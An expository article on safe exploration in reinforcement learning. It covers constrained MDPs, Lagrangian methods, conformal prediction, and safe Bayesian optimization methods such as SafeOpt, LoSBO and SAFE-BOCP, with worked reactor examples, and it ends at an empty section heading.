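# Bounding safety violations while a learning agent explores

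## The problem of exploring safely and what a guarantee can promise

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program learn by trial and error when some of the errors do harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, which measures how well the action served its purpose, and a numerical loss, which measures how badly it broke a safety constraint. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it usually gives a probability distribution over actions for each situation.

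A controller for a chemical reactor is one example. Hotter settings yield more product, but temperatures above some limit damage the vessel. The controller receives a reward for output and a loss of 1 whenever the temperature exceeds the limit, and nobody can tell it in advance exactly which settings will cause that.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes safe exploration in a short list of practical research problems. It defines exploration as taking actions that look second-best on present knowledge but teach the agent something. In a video game the worst result is a low score, but a robot helicopter that experiments near the ground can destroy itself. Common exploration rules ignore this difference. One picks a random action every so often, and another treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were excellent. Engineers can hard-code a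 few reflexes, such as climbing whenever the helicopter gets too low. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. They were still hopeful, because an agent may need very little prior knowledge to explore more safely. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

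### The constrained problem

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write the agent's task as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(X,A)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,A)] \le \alpha .$$

Here X is the situation, A is the action that policy π picks in it, r is the reward, and ℓ is the loss. The risk tolerance α is the highest expected loss the user will accept. When the loss is either 0 or 1, the expected loss is the violation rate.

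If the agent knew r and ℓ, this would be an ordinary optimization problem. It knows neither, and it observes whether an action is dangerous by taking it. Suppose the operator of a reactor wants 95% confidence that a new setting overheats the vessel at most 1% of the time, and has no evidence except trials of that setting. The agent must then run the setting 299 times without a single violation, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. If the setting is dangerous, the agent discovers this only when the vessel overheats. So a method that limits violations from the first step needs another source of information. It may assume that similar actions have similar consequences, start from a partial model of the environment, or use the records of a policy that already runs safely.

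The formula treats one decision at a time. Often an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, and the standard model for that is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent usually acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps. A constrained MDP adds a cost function and a limit on cost.

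The limit can apply to different quantities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common versions. The most popular caps the expected total cost of an episode. Another caps the probability that the agent enters any unsafe state during the episode, and a stricter family requires safety at every step. If the cost is the number of visits to unsafe states, a cap on the expected total also caps the probability, since the chance of at least one visit can't exceed the expected number of visits. The converse doesn't hold, because one episode can contain many visits. An expected count of 0.1 per episode could mean one violation in every tenth episode or ten violations in every hundredth. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, for a reactor much like the one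 above, that a cap on expected cost doesn't rule out any individual violation.

### Why penalties give no bound during training

The most obvious approach, subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each violation, does not cap the violation rate. An agent that gains more than λ from a violation will keep committing it, and nobody knows beforehand which λ corresponds to a rate of α.

Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the price as training proceeds. Write J for a policy's expected return, J_c for its expected cost and d for the cost limit. The agent maximizes J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), and after each round the multiplier λ moves by

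$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \eta\,\big(J_c(\pi_{t-1}) - d\big),$$

where η is a step size and λ never drops below zero. The price climbs only after a policy has gone over the limit. Violations are the signal the method learns from, so it can't rule them out while it is learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the multiplier as a running sum of past violations that reacts late and then overshoots; on two simulated driving tasks their baseline agents with plain multipliers were over the limit for 55% to 81% of training.

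Most theorems about these methods are weaker than they look. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual results bound the sum of violations over all episodes, counting an overcautious episode as a negative violation. An agent that alternates between unsafe and overcautious episodes can therefore have a total violation of zero. The underlying algorithm does oscillate around the solution, so the weakness is not only in the proofs. Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm of this type whose total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes when overcautious episodes cannot offset unsafe ones.

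Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, have since reduced that total to a nearly constant amount, however long the agent runs. They tighten the constraint early on, when the agent knows little, and relax it as data come in. The total is still not zero, and the result concerns each policy's expected cost in an MDP with finitely many states and actions.

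### Kinds of guarantee

In this area, "safe" can refer to several different mathematical statements. In the table, ℓ_t is the loss of the action at time t, T is the number of actions in the run, and δ is the failure probability, the chance that the guarantee as a whole does not hold.

| Kind of guarantee | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No violation in the whole run | P(ℓ_t = 0 for every t up to T) ≥ 1 − δ | How many violations occur, and how bad they are, when the guarantee fails |
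| Chance of violation per episode | P(at least one violation in the episode) ≤ α | The number of violations inside a bad episode |
| Marginal bound | E[ℓ] ≤ α for the next action, averaged over situations and calibration samples | The rate in one particular situation, or with one particular calibration sample |
| Long-run average | (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T)/T ≤ α plus a term that shrinks as T grows | When the violations happen |
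| Anytime-valid bound | P(true risk ≤ its stated bound at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ | How tight the bound is early on |

A figure of 5% means different things in different rows. Over 1,000 actions, a marginal bound with α = 5% allows about 50 violations in every run. A guarantee of no violation with δ = 5% allows none in 19 runs out of 20, but any number in the other run, up to all 1,000. Fifty scattered errors may be tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes misstates a fact, but probably not for the reactor. Zuo and colleagues make the same point about automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm that later good behaviour does not make up for.

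The two parameters can also appear together in a high-probability guarantee on a rate. Under such a guarantee, a method's violation rate after setup is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to set it up. Unlike a marginal bound, this protects the user against an unlucky calibration sample, but it still permits violations.

A long-run average is the easiest of these to misread. An agent that commits 50 violations in its first 50 actions and none in the next 950 has the same 5% average as an agent that spreads 50 violations evenly over all 1,000.

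A learning agent needs anytime validity because it checks its results after every action and takes more risks when they look good. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size the analyst fixed before seeing the data. Repeated checks make an error more likely, and twenty separate checks on fresh data, each with a 5% error rate, will produce at least one error 64% of the time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas et al., 2022) describes how to avoid this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with probability 1 − δ all contain the true value at once.

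One way to build a confidence sequence uses an imaginary gambler. For each candidate value of the unknown rate, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the analyst discards a candidate value as soon as the gambler betting against it holds 20 units, and the remaining values form the 95% confidence interval. Because this bound covers all times together, the analyst can check the results as often as they like. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) states explicitly that stopping because of what the data show does not reduce the coverage. However, the interval at any given sample size has to be wider than one that only needs to hold at that size.

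### A safe place to start

No method can rule out a violation on the first action unless someone already knows a safe action. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume the agent has a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit d. The agent begins by running only that policy and counting how often each action leads to each state. From these counts it forms a pessimistic cost estimate, which is the observed average plus a margin that shrinks with the number of visits. The agent starts to explore once the estimate for the known policy drops below the midpoint between c₀ and d. In every episode, it then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

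With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent ever runs then has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode can still exceed the limit, because the constraint applies only to the expected cost. The agent gives up some reward for this guarantee, and the leading term of the bound on that loss is proportional to 1/(d − c₀). If the starting policy's expected cost c₀ is only just within the limit d, the agent has little room to experiment and learns slowly. When the agent knows the expected cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues weakens to a total violation that stays bounded as episodes accumulate, and safe episodes may again offset unsafe ones in that total.

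The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists only one method that caps expected total cost, learns by interacting with the environment, and has a proof of safety both during and after training. Nearly all the listed methods that enforce a fixed safety limit at every step have such a proof, but they need stronger assumptions about the environment or earn less reward.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

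Some methods use no model of the environment and instead assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, because dealing an ace makes another ace less likely.

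Split conformal prediction turns this property into an error bound. The analyst splits past data into two parts, fits any kind of prediction model to the first, and uses the second as calibration data. Each calibration case gets a score that measures how poorly the model predicted it. With the n scores in increasing order, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new case, the method returns every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

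Suppose the model predicts reactor temperature, and on nine calibration runs its errors, in degrees and in order of size, were

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6.

For α = 10% the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the threshold is 2.6, and the method predicts a range of 2.6 degrees either side of the model's figure. If the next run's error and the nine old ones are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It is therefore among the nine smallest with probability 9/10, and in each of those cases it is at most 2.6. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model has large errors and therefore gives a wide range.

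With α = 5%, the position would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine calibration scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the range covers every temperature. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that this happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). A tolerance of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases to give a finite threshold.

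The resulting guarantee is marginal. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states that the probability is taken over the calibration cases and the new case together, and is not conditional on either. In the nine-run example, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors. With probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, all nine fall in the lower 80% of the error distribution, and future runs will then exceed the threshold more than 20% of the time, more than twice the nominal rate. Samples with larger maximum errors offset this in the average. A larger calibration set reduces the variation between samples but does not address differences between situations, so a range that is ample in steady operation may still be much too narrow at start-up.

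The controller can use the threshold by vetoing any proposed setting whose predicted temperature comes within 2.6 degrees of the limit. If a run passes the veto and still overheats, its prediction error must have been above 2.6 degrees. So, on average over calibration samples, at most 10% of proposals both pass and overheat. Conformal risk control extends this reasoning from yes-or-no errors to other bounded losses.

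### What a change of policy does

All of this holds only while the proposals come from the same source as the calibration runs, and exploration changes that source by design.

Suppose the calibration runs came from a safe reference policy, one whose violation rate the operator already accepts, and that this policy keeps the reactor cool. The engineers then train an optimized policy for output, and it tends to choose hot settings, where the model has seen few examples and makes larger errors. The new error is no longer equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, and may be the largest nearly every time. The counting argument then fails, and the operator could not tell this from the nine old errors.

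The agent does have one advantage over a forecaster facing an unexpected change in the world. As Prinster and colleagues observe, it knows exactly how any candidate policy would distribute its actions. Provided the environment itself stays the same, old data can stand in for new data once each observation carries the right weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[\ell(X,A)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A \mid X)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(A \mid X)}\;\ell(X,A)\right].$$

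The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under the new policy than under the safe one. Suppose the safe policy picks a hot setting 2% of the time and a cool one otherwise, and that the hot setting overheats the vessel in 30% of runs and the cool one in 1%. The safe policy's violation rate is about 1.6%. A new policy that picks the hot setting half the time would have a rate of 15.5%, and the formula gives the same figure by counting each hot run from the safe policy 25 times and each cool run about half a time. But 1,000 runs of the safe policy will include only about 20 hot ones, with perhaps six violations, and nearly the whole estimate depends on those six. If the safe policy never picks the hot setting, the ratio's denominator is zero and the old data contain no information about that setting's violation rate.

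Choosing among candidate policies makes the problem worse. Estimating the risk of many policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe favours whichever policy was lucky in the data. If twenty policies all have a true violation rate of 10% and each is tested on 50 actions of its own, there is a 91% chance that at least one shows two violations or fewer, an apparent rate of 4% or less. An operator with a tolerance of 5% would deploy it. Because the data helped to pick the policy, they can't be treated as independent calibration data for its future actions, and likelihood ratios alone do not correct this. In a learning loop the problem recurs every round, since the policy chosen from the last batch of data generates the next one. Prinster and colleagues call the resulting shift feedback covariate shift. Conformal methods that are valid for any policy fixed in advance lose their guarantee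 when the agent uses their output to select the policy.

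## Safe Bayesian optimization: SafeOpt and its conformal variant

Safe Bayesian optimization assumes that similar actions have similar consequences, so it does not need likelihood ratios. For example, running a reactor at 150 °C without trouble gives an operator some evidence about the safety of 151 °C, even if nobody has tried that temperature.

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. In the safe version, every trial must also satisfy a constraint that the algorithm does not know in advance. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced this problem and the SafeOpt algorithm. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and algorithms derived from it to tune robot controllers,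 a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. Prinster and colleagues also tested conformal policy control on constrained Bayesian optimization.

### How SafeOpt explores

The algorithm chooses from a finite set of settings. Trying a setting x returns the value f(x) of an unknown function plus noise, and f(x) must be at least h, the safety threshold, in every trial. In the 2015 version, f is both the objective and the constraint, as when a therapy has to stay above a minimum level of comfort. Later versions use separate functions for the objective and the constraint. For the reactor, the objective would be output, and f(x) would be the safety margin, which is how many degrees the vessel's temperature is below its limit, with h = 0.

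SafeOpt starts from a seed set, one or more settings that the operator already knows to be safe. It models f with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, tried or not. The process rests on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how closely the values at two settings go together. Typical kernels are near 1 for neighbours and near 0 for distant settings. After t trials with results y,

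$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the settings tried so far, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among those settings, and λ is the noise variance. The standard deviation is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

From these the algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on f,

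$$\underline{f}_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - c_t\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad \overline{f}_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + c_t\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where the multiplier c_t sets how cautious the bounds are. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten. It then enlarges the safe set S:

$$S_t = \{\,x' : \underline{f}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \ \text{ for some } x \in S_{t-1}\,\}.$$

The Lipschitz constant L caps how much f can change per unit of distance d. Suppose turning the reactor's dial one notch changes the margin by at most 2 degrees. If the lower bound at notch 40 is 6 degrees, then every notch from 37 to 43 is safe. If further trials at notch 40 raise its lower bound to 8 degrees, notches 36 and 44 join the safe set.

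SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of safe settings. Potential maximizers are settings whose upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound, so they might still be optimal. Expanders are settings that could enlarge the safe set if their true margin equaled its upper bound. Notch 43 is an expander if its upper bound is 3 degrees, since a true margin of 3 there would leave at least 1 degree at notch 44. It is not an expander if its upper bound is 1. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval across both groups. Repeated trials shrink the intervals in one group until the other has the widest, so this rule covers both expanding the safe set and improving the objective.

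SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. If notches 50 to 55 overheat the vessel, it never reaches notch 60, even if that setting is safe and the best overall. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best setting that can be reached from the seed through a chain of safe steps.

### The theorem and the norm behind it

Safety depends on the multiplier c_t, which must be large enough that the intervals contain the true f at every setting and every step. Each setting in S_t is then safe, because f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between a setting x in the old set and a new setting x′. How large c_t must be depends on how rough f is.

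The measure of roughness is the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). With a typical kernel, k(x, x_i) as a function of x is a smooth bump centred on x_i. Adding up such bumps with weights a_i gives a function, and its norm follows from the weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The RKHS consists of all such sums and their limits. Suppose that f has to drop from 1 at one point to −1 at another, and that k(x, x) = 1. If the points are far enough apart that the kernel between them is 0, the weights are 1 and −1, and the norm is √2, about 1.4. If they are close enough that the kernel between them is 0.9, the two bumps nearly cancel, so the weights must be 10 and −10, and the norm is √20, about 4.5. The same drop therefore requires a larger norm over a shorter distance. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for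 Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) notes that a function with a smaller norm is smoother or fits the kernel better.

When the trials are free of noise, the model's error at any setting is at most ‖f‖σ_t(x), so an upper bound B on the norm can serve directly as the multiplier. Noise adds a second term. One modern form is

$$c_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + K_t/\lambda\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

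where R bounds the scale of the noise and the determinant grows with the information the trials have supplied.

The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes a safe seed set, a correct Lipschitz constant, bounded zero-mean noise, and a known bound B on the norm ‖f‖. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole run violates the constraint, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds a setting within a chosen tolerance ε of the best reachable one.

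The multiplier in the original proof is much larger than the modern one. It is the square root of 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ), where γ_t is the most information that t trials could give about f. With B = 10, δ = 1% and γ_t as low as 1, the tenth trial needs an interval of about 315 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so the algorithm would hardly ever leave its seed set.

### Experiments with a wrong norm bound

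Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced that multiplier with a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. They infer that even the 2015 experiments relied on a shortcut of this kind. A multiplier of 2 gives roughly a 95% interval at a single setting, and only if f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt needs intervals that hold for one fixed function, at all settings and at all times.

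To test how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the band failed to do so for 27% of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, ranging from close to zero for some to close to 100% for others.

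They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions with norm 10, again 10,000 times each. Each run lasted 20 trials because real experiments of this kind are expensive, and δ was 1% wherever the algorithm used a norm bound. The researchers also gave the algorithm a sound Lipschitz bound computed from the true function. Performance in the table is the value of the final choice on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

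| Setting | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.86%, but the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, not to the average. An engineer has only one function and can't tell whether its rate is above the limit. With the correct bound there were no violations in a million runs, but in three runs out of ten the algorithm never started exploring. Doubling the bound stopped more than two thirds of the runs. A user who is unsure of the norm therefore can't simply choose a very large bound to be safe.

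The kernel also has to be right. Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm the true norm but a kernel four times too wide, suited to a much smoother function, and roughly a tenth of the runs violated the constraint.

These problems matter more because engineers can't work out the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Engineers can't tune the bound by trial and error either, because the safety constraint applies from the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues concluded that where every violation has serious consequences, an algorithm's safety should not depend on a norm bound.

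### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

Their own replacement is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It changes one line of SafeOpt. After a trial at x_t with result y_t, the algorithm adds to the safe set every setting x′ for which

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x') \ge h,$$

where E is a cap on the size of the noise. The proof fits in a sentence: the true value at x_t is at least y_t − E, and the value at x′ is lower by at most L·d(x_t, x′). If the reactor's operator measures a margin of 7 degrees with a thermometer that is never off by more than 1, the true margin is at least 6. At 2 degrees per notch, the next three notches on either side are safe.

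This guarantee is deterministic. If L and E are correct, no run contains a violation, so there is no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next. A poorly chosen kernel or multiplier can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, and the user may adjust both during a run. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

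The comparison favours LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers again took L from the true function and added 10%. In practice, someone has to supply L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024) suggests getting it from physical knowledge or detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials won't work, because those trials would already have to be safe. A 2026 review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, agrees that a Lipschitz bound is not trivial to find, but cites a team that used the method to tune a car's steering controller. An engineer can at least reason about a slope limit, for example by considering how much hotter the vessel can get per notch. The noise limit E is also a real restriction, because no finite E exists under the usual Gaussian model of noise.

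LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-optimal setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore some functions properly, although they saw no such failure in their experiments.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers still relied on the norm of f but tried to estimate it during the run. A finite number of trials can give only a lower bound on this norm. The smoothest curve through the data has a norm no larger than that of f, and f may have an unmeasured spike between two trials. Any upper bound therefore requires an extra assumption.

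*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that pass through the observed data, up to noise, and computes the norm of each. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms proposes a value for B. The algorithm accepts the proposal if it exceeds the average norm of the random functions plus a statistical margin for the finite sample. Otherwise it draws more functions, and eventually multiplies the proposal by a safety factor. In an illustration with a true norm of 1, the required value of B fell from 5.71 with 5 trials to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

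The extra assumption is that the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail, especially when the real function is very rough and there have been few trials, as at the start of a run. They proved that, under this assumption, the norm estimate is high enough with the stated probability, but left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work. In a test on a real pendulum balanced by a motor, there were no failures in 15 trials.

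*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provided that proof a year later. Its algorithm sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and takes a value near the top of the list, discarding fewer than 80 of the largest. Under the theorem, with confidence 1 − κ, the entire run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). At the values used in the experiments (κ = 1%, γ = 10%, δ = 1%), this lower bound is about 89%, well below the 99% SafeOpt would guarantee if the user knew the norm.

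The new algorithm did better in tests than the theorem guarantees. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. On a function with norm 5, the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum, while SafeOpt failed to find it in the available trials with B = 25 and violated the constraint with B = 1. The new algorithm also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks and in 30 trials on the real pendulum.

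Part of the improvement comes from estimating a separate norm for each small region around the trials. A function is often roughest where it is dangerous. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at each step. The state shrinks toward zero for a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially for a = 1.0001, so performance collapses across a tiny change in a. A single norm for the whole range has to be large enough to account for that collapse, which makes the algorithm overly conservative even far away from it.

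The 2025 theorem assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. The user no longer has to guess a number but must trust the procedure that generates the random functions, and the data cannot confirm that this procedure is right.

The most recent estimator has a firmer mathematical basis but a narrower use. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, evaluate a function on finer and finer grids and record the norm of the smoothest curve through each set of points. If the function is somewhat smoother than its RKHS requires, these norms approach the true one at a predictable rate, so a fitted curve can extrapolate to the limit. The method needs noise-free measurements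 and a function that is already safe to evaluate. It therefore suits approximating a controller that already works, but not exploration in which the next trial might be unsafe. New algorithms still assume that the norm is known, including the one in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which extends safe Bayesian optimization to more general kinds of noise.

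### Online conformal updates

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the constraint function, but it allows violations in up to a fraction α of trials, where the user chooses α. The method uses online conformal prediction because split conformal prediction requires exchangeable trials, and these are not exchangeable. It adjusts its margin after every observation and bounds the average violation rate over time, rather than the probability of a violation at each step.

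Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the Gaussian process and most of SafeOpt's machinery. A setting counts as safe if μ(x) − cσ(x) is at least 0, or if it belongs to the seed set. What changes is the multiplier c, which no longer comes from a formula containing B. Let v_t be 1 if trial t violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a running score e, which goes up after a violation and down after a safe trial:

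$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(v_t - a).$$

The step size η is positive, and a is an internal target slightly below α. The score e_t determines the multiplier c_t, which is the number of standard deviations within which a normal variable falls with probability e_t. A score of 0.95 gives c_t = 1.96, and a score of 0 or less gives c_t = 0. Once the score reaches 1, c_t is infinite and only the seed settings remain.

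The bound follows from adding up the updates. If V_T is the number of violations in T trials, the sum is

$$e_{T+1} = e_1 + \eta\,(V_T - aT), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{V_T}{T} = a + \frac{e_{T+1}-e_1}{\eta T}.$$

The violation rate can therefore exceed a by much only if the score grows very large, and it can't. A violation is possible only while the score is below 1, since at 1 or above the algorithm tries nothing but seed settings. One violation adds η(1 − a), so the score always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). This gives

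$$\frac{V_T}{T} \le a + \frac{1 + \eta(1-a) - e_1}{\eta T}.$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Zhang and colleagues choose *a* so that the right-hand side equals α exactly for the planned number of trials. No step of the derivation uses any property of the constraint function, so the bound holds even if the kernel is badly wrong. The derivation does require seed settings that are safe, an operator who sees after each trial whether it broke the constraint, and enough trials to keep *a* from going negative. With η = 2, a starting score of 0 and α = 5%, at least 30 trials are needed.

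With 100 trials, α = 10%, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the internal target a is about 8.6%. One violation raises the score from 0 to 1.83, and the algorithm returns to the seed settings. Each safe trial lowers the score by 0.17. After five safe trials the score is 0.97, and the algorithm can explore again with a wide margin of about 2.2 standard deviations. The margin falls to 1.3 after the sixth safe trial and to zero after the eleventh.

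The bound applies to a long-run average, so it doesn't restrict when violations occur. If the score starts at 0, the algorithm has no margin and its first exploratory trial may be unsafe, although a user can start with a score nearer 1. Safe trials also make room for later violations. In this example, fifty safe trials in a row lower the score to −8.6, and the algorithm could then commit six violations in succession before it had to retreat. The total over 100 trials would still be at most 10. The count also treats slight and severe breaches alike. For a reactor that the first overheating would destroy, the guarantee is useless because there are no later trials to bring the average down. LoSBO, or SafeOpt with a trustworthy norm bound, is the right tool in that case.

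When measurements of the constraint are noisy, an unsafe trial may look safe. The second version of the algorithm therefore counts a trial as a violation whenever the measured value falls below a small positive buffer. The buffer is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true violation in the run is counted and the violation rate is at most α. This version requires knowledge of how often large noise values occur, or at least a sample of the noise from which to estimate it.

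### How the conformal version performed

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on an artificial constraint function whose norm they knew. In runs of 20 trials with α = 10%, a correct kernel and a large enough B, SafeOpt had no violations, as its theorem guarantees, and reached about 83% of the best possible objective value. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%, so tolerating violations improved the result only slightly when SafeOpt's assumptions held.

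When both algorithms used a kernel three times too wide, SafeOpt's violation rate rose above 10%, while SAFE-BOCP stayed under its limit and reached 87.5%. In a longer test with 50 trials and α = 30%, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, even though its target was zero. With noisy measurements and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the requirement only when the noise was strong, because the noise widens its intervals and happens to offset the error.

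Two tests used more realistic data. In the first, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten people from a public data set of ratings. A recommendation was unsafe if the person had rated the film below 4 out of 5. Nobody can compute the norm of the function that describes a person's taste, so the researchers set B = 3 for SafeOpt, a value from earlier work. SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold despite its target of zero, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within every violation limit α they tried. The second test tuned temperature and acidity in a simulated chemical reactor over 50 trials. SAFE-BOCP met its limit at every noise level, and SafeOpt again did so only under strong noise.

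These results confirm that SafeOpt's guarantee no longer holds when its assumptions fail. They don't show that SAFE-BOCP is safer in general, since it can use its full allowance of violations even when a more careful method would have none.

### Conformal decision theory

The argument about the score doesn't depend on Gaussian processes. Conformal decision theory applies it to any decision rule with an adjustable level of caution, raising the level after a loss and lowering it after a success. Instead of a seed set, it requires the rule to be "eventually safe", meaning that for some level of caution and some number of steps K, the average loss falls below α if the rule stays at or above that level for K steps. SAFE-BOCP satisfies this in a single step, because an infinite multiplier leaves only safe settings.

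*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to driving on a simulated highway. A neural network forecasts how close the nearest car will be three steps ahead, and an online conformal update maintains a margin for the forecast's error. When the forecast, allowing for this margin, indicates danger, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. If the forecast errors lie between 0 and M, the share that exceed the margin in any stretch of W steps is at most α + (M + η)/(ηW). This bound is more informative than one on the average over the whole run, because it limits how many misses can fall within one stretch.

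The researchers trained both policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then raised the top speed to 40. Each drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The fast policy alone lasted 19.4 seconds on average. With switching, the average rose to 37.8 seconds, while the mean speed fell from 35.1 to 23.9 metres per second. Among policies that received the margin as an extra input and had to learn how to use it, the best lasted 25 seconds.

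The theorem here limits how often forecasts miss by more than the margin, not the crash rate. The simulated car could not drive slower than 20 metres per second, so even the cautious policy could not stop it, and some drives with switching still ended in a collision.

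## A shield built from sampled transition probabilities

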